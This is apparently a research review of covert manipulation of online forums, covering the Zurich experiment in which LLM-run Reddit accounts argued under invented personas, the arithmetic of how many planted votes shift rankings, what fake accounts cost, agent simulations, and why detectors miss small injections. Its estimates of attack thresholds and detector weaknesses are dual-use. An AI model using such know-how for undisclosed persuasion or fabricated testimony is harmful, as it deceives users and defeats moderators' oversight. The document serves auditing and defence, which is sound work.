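From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran the most direct test of LLM-written comments on Reddit, without the participants' knowledge. They used AI-powered accounts on r/changemyview, a subreddit with almost 4 million members, where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds.

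The researchers, who have remained anonymous, describe their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract. Their software selected new posts that an LLM could answer without knowing about recent events, and assigned each at random to one of three kinds of reply:

- **Generic.** The LLM saw only the post.
- **Personalised.** It also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another LLM from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
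- **Community style.** A model trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply.

For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and an LLM judge picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content. An account posted it after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes, so most of these comments arrived early in the discussion.

| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% range |
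|---|---|---|
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments, for comparison | 3% | 2–3% |

On these figures the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The comparison between the three AI versions is randomised, and it suggests that profiling the posters added almost nothing, since personalised and generic replies did about equally well. The comparison with humans is not randomised, and it sets early AI replies, each the best of 16, against direct replies from everyone who chose to write one, including people who came late or made little effort. The researchers say their results hold after they account for timing, but the abstract gives no figures for that analysis.

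Deleted posts could also make the gap between the accounts' delta rate and the human rate look much bigger than it was, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the researchers discarded more than half because they later disappeared, leaving 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, comments on the remaining posts won around 70 deltas. Even if no comment on the discarded posts won a delta, the rate across all 1,061 would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

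A delta also measures only part of a comment's influence on a discussion, because it comes mainly from the original poster, who has asked to be challenged and has a reason to be gracious. The abstract doesn't report whether other readers changed their minds or whether later commenters changed their tone or stance. It does report that the accounts gained over 10,000 comment karma, Reddit's measure of the votes a user's comments receive. That is between six and ten points per comment, but we can't tell whether this is high without comparable human comments.

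#### Why the results were never formally published

The subreddit bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. In April 2025 the moderators informed users in *META: Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, reporting that the accounts had posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also said that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without first consulting the university's ethics commission, which had originally authorised different ones.

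The moderators asked the university to prevent publication. The university replied that the commission had no legal power to do so and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance. It also gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers then decided not to publish, the university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). By then, Reddit's chief lawyer had called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was preparing legal demands. The results are therefore available only as an abstract, and others don't have the full paper they would need to check the comparison with human comments.

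The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. 404 Media also found that the instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The disclosure may have affected the community more than the comments did. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they did not. Nobody has measured this loss of trust, a possible harm of planted comments that counts of deltas or replies would not show.

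#### What the released comments can show

After the disclosure, Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used an LLM to classify all 1,532, and people checked samples. It found that 43% of the comments claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history, and 46% referred to the identity of the person addressed. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which an LLM does not have, and 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research.

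The archive shows how often the accounts invented a persona to go with an argument. This makes the delta rates harder to interpret, because a poster may have been persuaded by a false claim of personal experience rather than by the reasoning. The difference could matter to a forum, which might welcome better arguments from an LLM that disclosed what it was but would not welcome made-up testimony.

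Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 93% of the AI comments disagreed with the person addressed. They contrast this with earlier research, which found agreement and disagreement about equally common in human comments. The difference is probably weak evidence about AI, because the subreddit requires every direct reply to a post to challenge the poster's view, while replies further down may agree. A fair comparison would match the AI comments with human replies to the same posts, which the researchers name as a priority for future work.

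The archive doesn't record which model or which of the three methods produced each comment, so nobody can use it to explain why the community-style replies did worse. The analysis covers only the text and doesn't test whether invented identities won more deltas. The experiment almost never placed two comments in the same thread (1,532 comments across 1,515 threads), so it provides no evidence about coordinated accounts that back each other up.

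Oda and colleagues had found GPT-4's comments too generic to use, but that technical obstacle soon disappeared. The Zurich system used newer models and kept only the best of its drafts. According to the abstract, r/changemyview users never publicly suspected that its comments were AI-generated, though this doesn't establish whether software could have detected them.

### What is known for each outcome

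The table sets out the most useful measurement for each outcome and the main reason for caution in applying it to LLM-run accounts.

| Outcome | Measured effect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Later tone | Three hostile first comments raised the share of hostile comments by 12 to 19 points (Cheng and colleagues) | Everyone had to comment |
| Later stance | Two opposing comments brought mostly supportive interactions (Donati and Song) | Few interactions were written comments |
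| Readers' beliefs | Up to six opposing comments shifted attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations (Donati and Song) | Real users wrote the comments; no later follow-up |
| Volume of replies | Two opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by 43%; supportive ones had no clear effect (Donati and Song) | Very low starting rate; no separate figure for replies |

None of these studies randomised both the order of comments and whether a person or an LLM wrote them. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the first comments but didn't test the same comments lower in the thread. The ArgumentBot experiment varied whether an LLM took part and how it was labelled, but the LLM's messages appeared at set intervals and no group received equivalent messages from a person. The Zurich researchers randomised the delay before each comment, though mostly within a narrow range, and an LLM wrote every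 comment they posted.

A platform could fill this gap on a test forum with participants who have agreed to take part. It would make several copies of the same thread, leave one unchanged, and add a comment to each of the others, either at the top or lower down. A person would write some of the added comments and an LLM the others, all with the same stance and similar length. Whether a comment is labeled as human or AI should vary independently of who wrote it, because readers may react to what a comment says, to who they think wrote it, or to both. Participants would answer questions about their beliefs afterwards, and again some weeks later.

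Such an experiment would need about 260 comments per group, each from a different person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point change in tone like the one Cheng and colleagues found. Detecting a shift in beliefs of 0.12 standard deviations would take about 1,100 readers per group. If the difference between LLM and human authorship were half as large as either effect, detecting it would take four times as many people. These numbers apply if participants can't see one another's comments. If they can, the platform has to count threads as well as people, and it will need many more participants.

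Until someone runs that experiment, the figures for human-written comments are the best starting point for LLM-written comments that readers believe a person wrote. Simulations with many AI commenters can explore what larger groups of accounts might do, but they can't replace measurements of real readers.

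## Estimating how many votes and comments are enough

Four planted votes can carry a post to the top of a quiet community but make no visible difference in a busy one, so the number needed varies by community. An auditor can estimate it from a few measurements. Votes and comments need separate estimates because an account can vote only once on an item but can write many comments. Only the number of votes needed therefore sets a minimum number of accounts.

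### The four inputs

To estimate how many votes would change the display, the auditor needs:

- *H*, the organic votes that a typical item receives while its position is settling;
- *G*, the gap, which is how many votes beyond *H* the item needs by the end of that time to reach the next place that many more people see;
- *f*, the share of planted votes that the forum counts;
- *R*, the extra organic votes that readers add because of the planted ones.

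If someone plants *k* votes, the item gains *f* × *k* + *R* votes on average. It closes the gap when that equals *G*, so

*k* = (*G* − *R*) / *f*

A platform can measure *H* and *G* from its logs. It should measure the gap to a position where exposure changes sharply, such as the end of the first page. An outsider who knows only a community's traffic can roughly estimate *H* using Glenski and colleagues' estimate that 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. At that rate, ten planted votes match the organic votes of 4,000 visitors. Their data did not measure this rate directly, so the estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

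The share of votes that survive filtering, *f*, is the hardest input for an outsider to find. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts in the Zurich experiment within two weeks, hiding their posts without telling them. The other 13 (38%) survived. But those accounts were writing comments, and a ban in the second week comes far too late to stop a vote from affecting the ranking in the first hour.

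Measurements on other platforms have the same limitation. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake likes, comments, shares and views for their own posts on seven platforms in late 2025, none of them Reddit. Four weeks later, 43% of this engagement remained on X, 56% on YouTube, 79% on Facebook and all of it on Bluesky. VKontakte, a Russian network, had removed 96% of the fake accounts after five weeks, but 70% of the engagement was still there after four weeks. An auditor should therefore ask what share of planted votes counted while the ranking was settling, and whether deleting an account also deletes its votes. The illustrations below assume that half of the planted votes count.

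The single-vote experiments suggest that *R* is between zero and 25% of an item's organic votes. We apply that percentage once to all the injected votes together, because van de Rijt and colleagues found that four ratings helped a review no more than one did. Glenski and colleagues expected several artificial votes to produce more herding than one, but did not test this. If they are right, the upper ends of the ranges below are too low.

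### Three illustrations

The numbers for *H* and *G* in this table are invented. The first two columns describe a new post, and the third describes a comment in a very busy thread that the forum sorts by score.

| | Small community | Mid-sized community | Very busy thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic votes, *H* | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Votes needed for the more visible place | 5 | 20 | 150 |
| Gap, *G* | 3 | 10 | 50 |
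| Readers' response, *R* | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 25 |
| Planted votes for a roughly even chance, *k* | 5 to 6 | 15 to 20 | 50 to 100 |

The formula uses only averages, but an item sometimes gets more organic votes than usual and needs less help, and the filter sometimes catches more of the planted votes. To turn the averages into probabilities, we assume that organic votes follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that arrive independently at a steady rate, and that the forum counts or drops each planted vote on the toss of a coin. The next table gives the chance that the item reaches the more visible place. In each range, the lower figure assumes that readers don't respond to the planted votes, and the higher one assumes a 25% response.

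| Planted votes | Small community | Mid-sized community | Very busy thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 4 | 36–47% | 2–9% | Under 1% to 2% |
| 8 | 77–83% | 6–21% | Under 1% to 4% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 54–76% | Under 1% to 10% |
| 50 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 1–51% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 51–98% |

The readers' response hardly matters in the small community, because the planted votes nearly close the gap by themselves. It is the most important factor in the busy thread, where it raises the chance of success with 50 planted votes from 1% to 51%. The estimate is therefore most reliable for the small community, which also requires the fewest accounts.

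The upper figures for the busy thread are also hard to believe, because they assume that planted votes would attract 25 organic ones. On the news site, one upvote led to about half an additional vote for a comment, and on Reddit it produced no clear gain. The lower end of each range is therefore the better guide for the busy thread.

Filtering has a large effect in all three cases. If the forum counted every planted vote, four votes would give the post in the small community an 86–92% chance, and ten would give the post in the mid-sized community a 54–80% chance. If only 38% counted, the number of planted votes needed for an even chance without any response would rise to about 8, 26 and 131 in the three cases.

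The coin-toss assumption may overstate the attacker's chances, because a filter that recognises coordinated accounts will tend to drop all their votes or none of them. If it catches the whole group half of the time, eight votes give the post in the small community a 53% chance of success instead of 77%. Adding more accounts barely helps, because group detection caps the chance of success. A filter that drops votes individually only raises the number of accounts required.

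If an item has to pass only one rival to reach a higher position, an account can close two votes of the gap by upvoting the item and downvoting the rival. An auditor who counts only upvotes could therefore overestimate the number of accounts needed by a factor of two.

The Poisson assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. Real votes are far more uneven than it implies, so some posts will be one vote short of a better place and others will be nowhere near it. A platform can avoid the assumption by taking every post from a past month, calculating how many votes short of a better place each one was when its position settled, and counting how many would have reached it with two, four or eight more. This produces a table like the one above from the community's own history.

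### Tests with several votes

*Weapons of Mass Distraction* (Desai, Slaviero and Meer, 2014), from the security consultancy Thinkst, reports the best-known test with several votes, which used about 50 fake accounts on Reddit. On small subreddits, upvotes from these accounts easily got a new article onto the front page. On large ones such as r/worldnews, 50 accounts were not enough for what the paper calls "a full win", though they did better when they also downvoted competing posts.

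According to VICE, the small subreddit was r/netsec, an information security forum with about 130,000 subscribers, while r/worldnews had more than 6 million. Even on r/worldnews, the team pushed a post down from 70 points to 30. If it used all of its roughly 50 accounts and nobody else changed their vote, about four fifths of those downvotes counted. That would put *f* well above the half assumed in the illustrations, although real users who then downvoted the post could account for some of the fall. VICE also reports that moderators on r/netsec identified only 20 of the 50 accounts.

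These results fit the general pattern in the illustrations, where 50 accounts are plenty in a small or mid-sized community but may not be enough in a very busy one. They can't confirm the percentages, because getting posts to the front page "with ease" is not a success rate, and 50 accounts is only an upper limit on the number needed in r/netsec, where five might have been enough.

The test also had serious ethical problems. The team experimented on people who had not agreed to take part, and its downvotes reduced the audience for other users' posts. At one stage it downvoted every new article on both subreddits as it appeared, and r/netsec's moderators noticed and reported this to Reddit's staff. The researchers did not apologise to the communities until the following year. Meer told VICE that reporting the results to the moderators "completely fell through the cracks". Glenski and colleagues,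 by contrast, had approval from their university's review board and cast one random vote per post. But their experiment still changed what people saw without asking them, which is a good reason to replay logged votes instead.

In a cruder test in 2016, journalists Phil Harper and Jay McGregor got two made-up stories onto Reddit's front page for less than $200, according to SiliconANGLE's *Move over, Facebook* (2016). Such manipulation was therefore possible and cheap at the time, but we can't estimate its success rate well without knowing how many attempts failed.

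*Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting* (Carman, Koerber and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same question for two kinds of thread. Political threads may well differ from apolitical ones in both *H* and *R*, because readers arrive with stronger opinions and more of them may vote, so an auditor should estimate both values separately for each kind. To compare any boosting study with the table, the auditor needs to know how many votes the researchers added, how many of those the forum counted, and whether the researchers assigned them to threads at random.

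Real covert groups can be larger than these estimates require. On Disqus, a commenting system that many news sites use, Desai and colleagues found 186 linked accounts that had posted 7,269 comments over four months, mainly on CNN, Al Jazeera and the Jerusalem Post, and had voted for one another's comments. The accounts averaged 39 comments each, so none had to be unusually active. The team also found comment systems on which a few spam flags could make a comment disappear. A forum that hides items after a fixed number of flags should make the same estimate for flags, because the threshold may be lower than any gap in votes.

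### What accounts cost

Money is unlikely to limit an injection of this size. Many platforms check a new account by sending a code to a phone number. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of the cost of getting round that check. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID.

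When the Cambridge researchers tried to buy verification for fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. At the US price, with no refunds for failures, verifying 20 accounts would cost about $5 to $25, and verifying 100 would cost about $26 to $124. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found ready-made accounts on seven platforms for 1 to 72 euro cents each.

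These figures don't include a price for Reddit accounts, and an account with no history may be of little use on a forum that discounts votes from new users. Building a believable history takes time as well as money. Still, the prices are low enough that a forum can't rely on the cost of registration to keep out 20 or even 100 injected accounts.

### Simulated populations

Researchers have also used simulations to estimate how many planted accounts it would take to change opinions. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 200 LLM agents to simulate human users in an online discussion. Each agent had a starting stance and a tendency to change it, both based on a real Reddit user's history. They then added agents that always argued against the majority's position, and tracked the stance of every post.

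In a discussion of abortion, adding 5 or 20 such agents made no detectable difference. An effect appeared with 40 and grew with 80 and 160. But in a separate simulation with 50 users, a single opposing agent had an effect. The share of users who took its side was 10.4% when no users could see its posts, 23.4% when half could and 42.9% when all could.

*Are social bots a real threat?* (2019), an earlier simulation, used simple rules instead of LLMs. It was based on the "spiral of silence", the theory that people who believe they are in the minority stop speaking up, which makes their side look even smaller. It found that in a highly polarised network, bots making up 2–4% of participants could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases. The effect is smaller than it sounds, because each of two evenly matched sides would prevail half of the time without bots. The result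 also depended on how densely the network was connected and where in it the bots were.

In a third simulation, *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) made a tenth of the agents in LLM populations stubborn. The average opinion moved by at most 0.15 on the study's scale, but agreement became harder. With the smallest model in the comparison, the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%.

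| Simulation | Planted share of all participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 200 users | 2% or 9% | No detectable shift |
| He and colleagues, 200 users | 17% | First visible effect |
| He and colleagues, 200 users | 29% | 12.5-point gain for the planted side |
| He and colleagues, 50 users | 2%, visible to everyone | 32.5-point gain for the planted side |
| *Are social bots a real threat?* | 2–4% | Tipped opinion in two of three cases |
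| *Network Topology Does Not Matter* | 10% | Average barely moved; consensus became rarer |

A planted share of 2% has no effect in one row and the largest effect in another, so the number of accounts can't explain the results by itself.

#### Exposure and headcount

The two simulations by He and colleagues differ in how much of the planted material each user saw. In the larger simulation, 20 planted agents among 200 users wrote about one post in eleven, and their posts competed with everyone else's. The single agent in the smaller simulation reached all 50 users.

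Their test of posting frequency supports this explanation. Eighty planted agents had a substantial effect when they posted in every round, but almost none when they posted in every eighth round. At that lower rate, 80 agents produce as many posts as ten agents posting every round, and a group of ten would be expected to fail because groups of 5 and 20 both did.

*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) made a more direct comparison by holding exposure constant and varying only the number of sources. It tested LLM agents that voted on one another's posts and found no reliable advantage for spreading a message over many sources. People might react differently, because agreement among apparent strangers can look like public opinion, as it seems to have done to Democrats in Donati and Song's survey.

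Real accounts also vary enormously in the attention they get. Reddit identified 944 accounts it suspected of belonging to a Russian troll farm. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* reports that 662 of them had no karma, while the most successful had 99,493 points. Counting all 944 as equally influential would greatly exaggerate the reach of most and understate that of the most successful one. Comment volume can also be concentrated in a few accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that four accounts, 0.02% of users, wrote 131,399 comments on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, or 32.4% of the total. That share measures output rather than readership, so it doesn't prove that the four accounts had a third of the influence.

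*The strength of weak bots*, by Keijzer and Mäs, analyses a model in which bots with little direct contact with people can still spread falsehoods through a network. On a ranked forum, an auditor should therefore count the views that planted items received and then check whether real users repeated the items' claims elsewhere.

The number of accounts voting for a comment affects how many people see it, so ten accounts that lift one comment to the top of a thread may accomplish more than ten that each leave a comment where nobody looks. The same accounts can also vote for several items. If three planted comments each need 15 to 20 votes to stay visible, the same 15 to 20 accounts can supply the votes for all three.

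#### Why simulated people are weak evidence

The simulations can show which conditions matter, but their thresholds don't transfer to a real forum. He and colleagues checked that their simulated users took up the assigned stances and drifted roughly as the Reddit users had. They did not check whether the agents respond to persuasion as people do, and the thresholds depend on that. They also measured stance from what the agents wrote, so they can't distinguish a change of belief from a change in what an agent is willing to post.

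Eighty planted agents gained 33.2 points on capitalism, 21.5 on Brexit and 12.5 on abortion, but only 0.5 on feminism. The researchers explain these differences by the strength of the existing consensus. That is hard to reconcile with their runs without planted agents, in which 89.4% of users ended up favouring capitalism and 79.5% feminism. Capitalism had the larger majority of the two, yet opinion on it moved more.

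The results of withdrawing the agents early raise a similar doubt. When the 80 agents on abortion left after 10 of the 50 rounds, their side finished 1 point higher than it would have without them. When they left after 30 rounds, it finished 5.5 points higher. The paper treats this as equivalent to staying to the end, but agents that stayed to the end in the main experiment raised their side by 12.5 points. Unless the settings differed, results can vary between runs by as much as the effects being measured.

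The choice of model also matters. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, making a tenth of the agents stubborn nearly eliminated consensus in one model but cut it only from 100% to 83.3% in another. *Indirect tipping* (2026) studied how large a committed group must be to overturn a convention, such as which of two colour names a population uses. The required size differed between models and between conventions. It became more predictable as populations grew from 100 to 10,000 agents, but even a precise threshold for one model's agents does not establish the threshold for people.

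The way researchers measure opinions can produce a false pattern. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), which reports 595 simulations with 64 to 4,096 agents, opinions seemed to shift less in larger populations. The likely reason is that the researchers surveyed the agents every 250 steps, by which time a smaller share of a large population had been able to read or write anything. Someone looking for a critical mass could easily have concluded that larger groups are harder to sway. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls LLM-based social simulation "an emerging but still unreliable methodology" and uses simpler agents whose rules can all be inspected.

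Real users can also respond less than a model assumes, as Oda and colleagues found with their Reddit awards. An auditor can use a simulation to choose what to measure, such as visibility or posting frequency, and then measure it on the forum.

### How few accounts are enough

In a quiet community, 5 to 10 accounts would probably be enough to raise a post's displayed position when a gap of about three votes separates it from a much more visible place. Under the assumptions above, they would succeed between about half and nine tenths of the time. We have moderate confidence in this estimate because it follows mostly from arithmetic, depends little on herding, and is consistent with the r/netsec test. In a mid-sized community, 15 to 30 accounts is a reasonable first guess, but our confidence is low until someone measures the gap. In a very busy thread, we are fairly confident that a handful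 of votes is not enough, but much less sure whether the number needed is 50 or several hundred.

Changing later comments may take fewer accounts, because the planted comments only need to be read. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, three hostile first comments made later ones more hostile, and one to three accounts could write that many. There is moderate confidence that so few accounts can change the tone of a small thread, but low confidence that they can change the position it takes, since opposing comments on Facebook mostly prompted the post's supporters to comment. In a long thread, the planted comments would also need enough votes to stay visible.

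Votes can also affect later comments more slowly, by influencing whether people write again. In a Reddit field experiment reported in *Inequalities in online discourse* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development), participants who received more upvotes than downvotes were more likely to write again the next day. People who write popular comments may simply be keener, so the votes may not be the cause. In *Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are*, Das and Lavoie (2014) fitted a model of such feedback to 174,783 posts and comments by 1,696 Reddit users, then simulated a few users who gave votes and replies only in one new community. These users stopped after 200 rounds. Some of the communities had never caught on, others flourished and then failed, and the rest kept going without help. The same effort produced all three outcomes, which is another reason to report a probability.

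Beliefs take the fewest accounts to change in individual readers but are the hardest to shift across a whole audience. Donati and Song moved attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations with two opposing comments under each of three posts, which two accounts could have written. But only about 3 in 1,000 people in their Facebook experiment expanded the post. If only those people saw the comments, the average shift across everyone the post reached would be about 0.0004 standard deviations, too small for a survey to detect. On a forum where a quarter of those who see a post read the planted comments, the average shift would be 0.03 standard deviations. Confidence is moderate that two accounts can sway some of the people who read their comments, but low that the change lasts or would be the same size for comments written by LLMs.

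## Detecting a small injection

To protect a quiet community, a detection system has to detect 5 to 10 accounts voting on one post, or 1 to 3 accounts commenting in one thread. Most detection methods look for much larger activity, such as hundreds of similar messages or accounts that act together for weeks.

Four kinds of evidence can expose planted activity.

| Evidence | What it measures | Who can see it |
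|---|---|---|
| Text | Whether a comment reads as if an LLM wrote it | Anyone |
| Account history | An account's age, past activity and technical details | Outsiders see public posts and comments; only the platform sees the rest |
| Coordination | Whether several accounts post similar things, or post at similar times, more often than chance would explain | Anyone, for posts and comments |
| Vote records | Which accounts voted on which items, and when | Only the platform |

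Votes carry no text, and outsiders can't see who cast them. An account that only votes therefore gives moderators and researchers almost nothing to examine.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a forum has 10,000 active accounts, of which 1% are planted. A detector catches 95% of the planted accounts and wrongly flags 2% of real users. It would flag 95 planted accounts and 198 real ones, so only about a third of its flags would be right. That share would rise to 84% if 10% of accounts were planted, and fall below 5% if 0.1% were. For 90% of its flags to be right when 1% of accounts are planted, the detector could wrongly flag only about one real user in a thousand.

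Published accuracy figures can hide this problem, because a detector that never flagged anyone in the forum above would be 99% accurate. Xiong and colleagues found that some studies of bot detection report accuracy above 98%, while others report that up to 29.6% of LLM-enhanced bots escaped detection.

A small injection lowers the base rate of planted votes. Suppose 100 posts have 40 votes each, and five of the votes on one post are planted. The same detector would flag about 5 planted voters and 80 real ones, so only 6% of its flags would be right.

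Counting flags per post works better. If the platform investigates every post with at least four flagged voters, it has a 99% chance of picking out the post with the injection. It will also pick out 0.8 innocent posts on average, so a little over half of its investigations will be justified. This calculation assumes that wrong flags are scattered at random. If the detector tends to flag newcomers, a post that newcomers like could collect four flags without any manipulation. The calculation also assumes a 95% catch rate, which may be too optimistic for LLM-run accounts.

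### Text

A text detector estimates whether an LLM wrote a comment. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) trained one to distinguish real Telegram posts from posts that an LLM had written in the style of the same channels. The detector achieved an AUC of 0.96, meaning that when given a random real post and a random LLM post, it rated the LLM post as more likely to be LLM-written 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

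A detector with an AUC of 0.96 can still miss many LLM posts or wrongly flag many real ones. If its scores for each kind of post follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 66% of LLM posts while wrongly flagging 2% of real ones. To catch 95% of LLM posts, it would have to flag about 20% of real ones.

The test was also easier than the task forum operators face, because the detector had examples from the same model that wrote the posts. Forum operators don't know which model an attacker uses. Subject matter may also have helped the detector, since the LLM wrote about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran about twice as often as the real channels did.

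Even a perfect detector of AI text would not identify injections, because real users also write with AI and a planted comment may be written by a person without it. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) estimates that around 5% of Reddit content is AI-generated, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and partly credits Reddit's volunteer moderators for the difference. Some of that 5% will come from people who asked a chatbot to tidy up their own opinions.

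Readers and moderators can't reliably detect AI-generated comments either. The Zurich researchers reported that users of r/changemyview never publicly suspected their accounts of using AI. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 Reddit moderators about AI-generated content, and the paper's title quotes a doubt about how much of it moderators catch. A detector that is unsure about one comment can become more confident after analyzing fifty from the same account, but in a small injection each account may write only one.

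### Account history

An account's history shows how it behaved before the vote or comment in question. Outsiders can collect its public posts but may miss some, because Reddit lets users hide their posting history, according to PPC Land.

The platform sees much more. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) describes how Reddit accidentally showed some moderators its spam filter's internal notes in 2021. The notes recorded an account's age and karma, the number of reports against it, and details of its email provider, internet connection and browser. An account that only votes still leaves most of these traces, so the platform can assess it before it has written anything. Reddit now also requires some suspicious accounts to prove that a person runs them.

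#### The map of Reddit's bots

Sun and colleagues used public histories to build the fullest available map of bots on Reddit. They started from two projects that record when users reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to an account, and kept the 3,389 accounts with at least ten such replies. They then grouped the accounts by 23 features, including how regularly each one posts, how many communities it posts in, how varied its vocabulary is and how similar its comments are to the ones it replies to.

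This produced 18 types, including moderation bots, entertainment bots and bots that post about politics. The types overlap considerably, and the grouping scored 0.245 on a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups and values near zero mean overlapping ones.

The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and started to fall in early 2022. That doesn't show that covert manipulation fell, since the map probably undercounts covert bots. One of the two labelling projects also stopped in 2023, so the map may miss more of the recent bots.

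The map is therefore a good description of bots that users recognise, but it can't show how many accounts were planted. Most of its features also come from what an account writes, so they would be blank for an account that only votes.

#### Losses on LLM-driven accounts

Antonakaki and Ioannidis report that detectors trained on traditional datasets of older bots were less accurate on accounts from BotSim, a simulation of a botnet driven by LLMs. This would be expected if the detectors had learned to recognise repetitive scripts. The loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller on a live forum.

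Short posting histories are a problem for any detector. *The Moltbook Illusion* used the regularity of the intervals between posts to try to distinguish agents that post on an automatic schedule from agents that people prompt by hand. The method needs at least five posts per account, and only 9,838 of 55,932 agents (18%) had that many. Some agents were also reclassified when the observation period was extended from ten to fourteen days, because their posting no longer looked regular.

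On Reddit, about half of commenters write only one comment in a month. A platform can't treat a short history as proof of manipulation without suspecting a large share of its real users.

### Coordination between accounts

Coordination detectors compare accounts to find pairs or groups that share text, links, ideas or timing more often than independent users would. An account that looks normal on its own may stand out when compared with others.

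#### Campaigns with known members

These detectors are hard to test on live platforms because nobody knows which accounts are really coordinated. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore added invented campaigns to a copy of real data. They collected about a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, which broadcast to subscribers, and mixed in 5, 10 or 20 fictitious channels run by an LLM. Each fictitious channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts promoting the campaign's message. The campaigns' claims were about invented organisations or vague rumours.

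Simple checks for identical text, shared links or near-simultaneous posting worked on campaigns that had the feature they looked for, but did about as well as chance on the others. Comparing the words in posts was more robust, but its AUC fell to 0.63 when a campaign had only five channels.

Comparing the meaning of posts worked best. It detected every campaign that published four messages per channel per day, with an AUC of 1.00, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. The number of channels made no difference at that volume.

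It did much worse on quieter campaigns. When each of ten channels published one vaguely worded message a day, the AUC was still 0.94 for one style of campaign and 0.87 for another. But an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found one campaign channel in the first case and usually none in the second. In the second case, a threshold low enough to catch eight of the ten campaign channels would also have flagged 16.6% of the real channels, or roughly 30, so about four in five flags would have been wrong.

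Even the quiet campaigns were large for a forum thread. Ten channels posting once a day produce 140 messages in two weeks, whereas three hostile comments may be enough to change the tone of a small discussion. Telegram channels also differ from forum accounts, so the exact figures don't apply to forums, but low volume probably makes detection harder there too, because a detector based on repeated similarity has fewer messages to compare.

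The detector wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. In the hardest case, it flagged about 30% of channels in a group the researchers call alternative geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some groups were small, so these rates are rough. Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain that the detector mistook channels for a campaign when they relayed the same sources. A forum's detector could make the same mistake with a community whose members share links and repeat familiar arguments, so an auditor should ask for false-flag rates by community.

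#### When ordinary users also write with LLMs

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaigns inside a simulation of Telegram in which LLMs wrote most of the ordinary posts. The comparison of meanings had an AUC of only about 0.6 in this test. The simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones, so they already looked like a coordinated campaign. The campaigns' fictitious channels also published more cover posts in this test, which will have made them harder to find.

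Some simulated channels restated the campaign's claims in their own posts. In two of the runs, the detector flagged 60-odd innocent channels, 11 of which had done this. Using a detector on a forum might likewise get real users punished because a planted comment had persuaded them.

The simulation exaggerates how alike people are, even people who use AI. But it suggests that coordination will become harder to detect from text if many real users use the same few models to write their comments.

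#### The early commenters on Moltbook

Comment timing exposed a group of accounts that text comparison would have missed. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments on Moltbook, and it identified 877 cases in which they commented on the same post. In those cases, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 75.6% of the gaps were under a minute.

They also commented early, on average about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters. Between 97% and 99% of the posts they chose had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60% for ordinary comments. Their comments would therefore have been among the first that readers saw.

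The text of the comments, however, varied more within each of these accounts than within ordinary ones. Average similarity between comments by the same account was 0.157 for these accounts and 0.258 for ordinary accounts, with higher values meaning more alike. The study treats this as evidence of varied prompts or more than one operator. The timing is strong evidence that the accounts were coordinated, but weaker evidence that a single person ran them.

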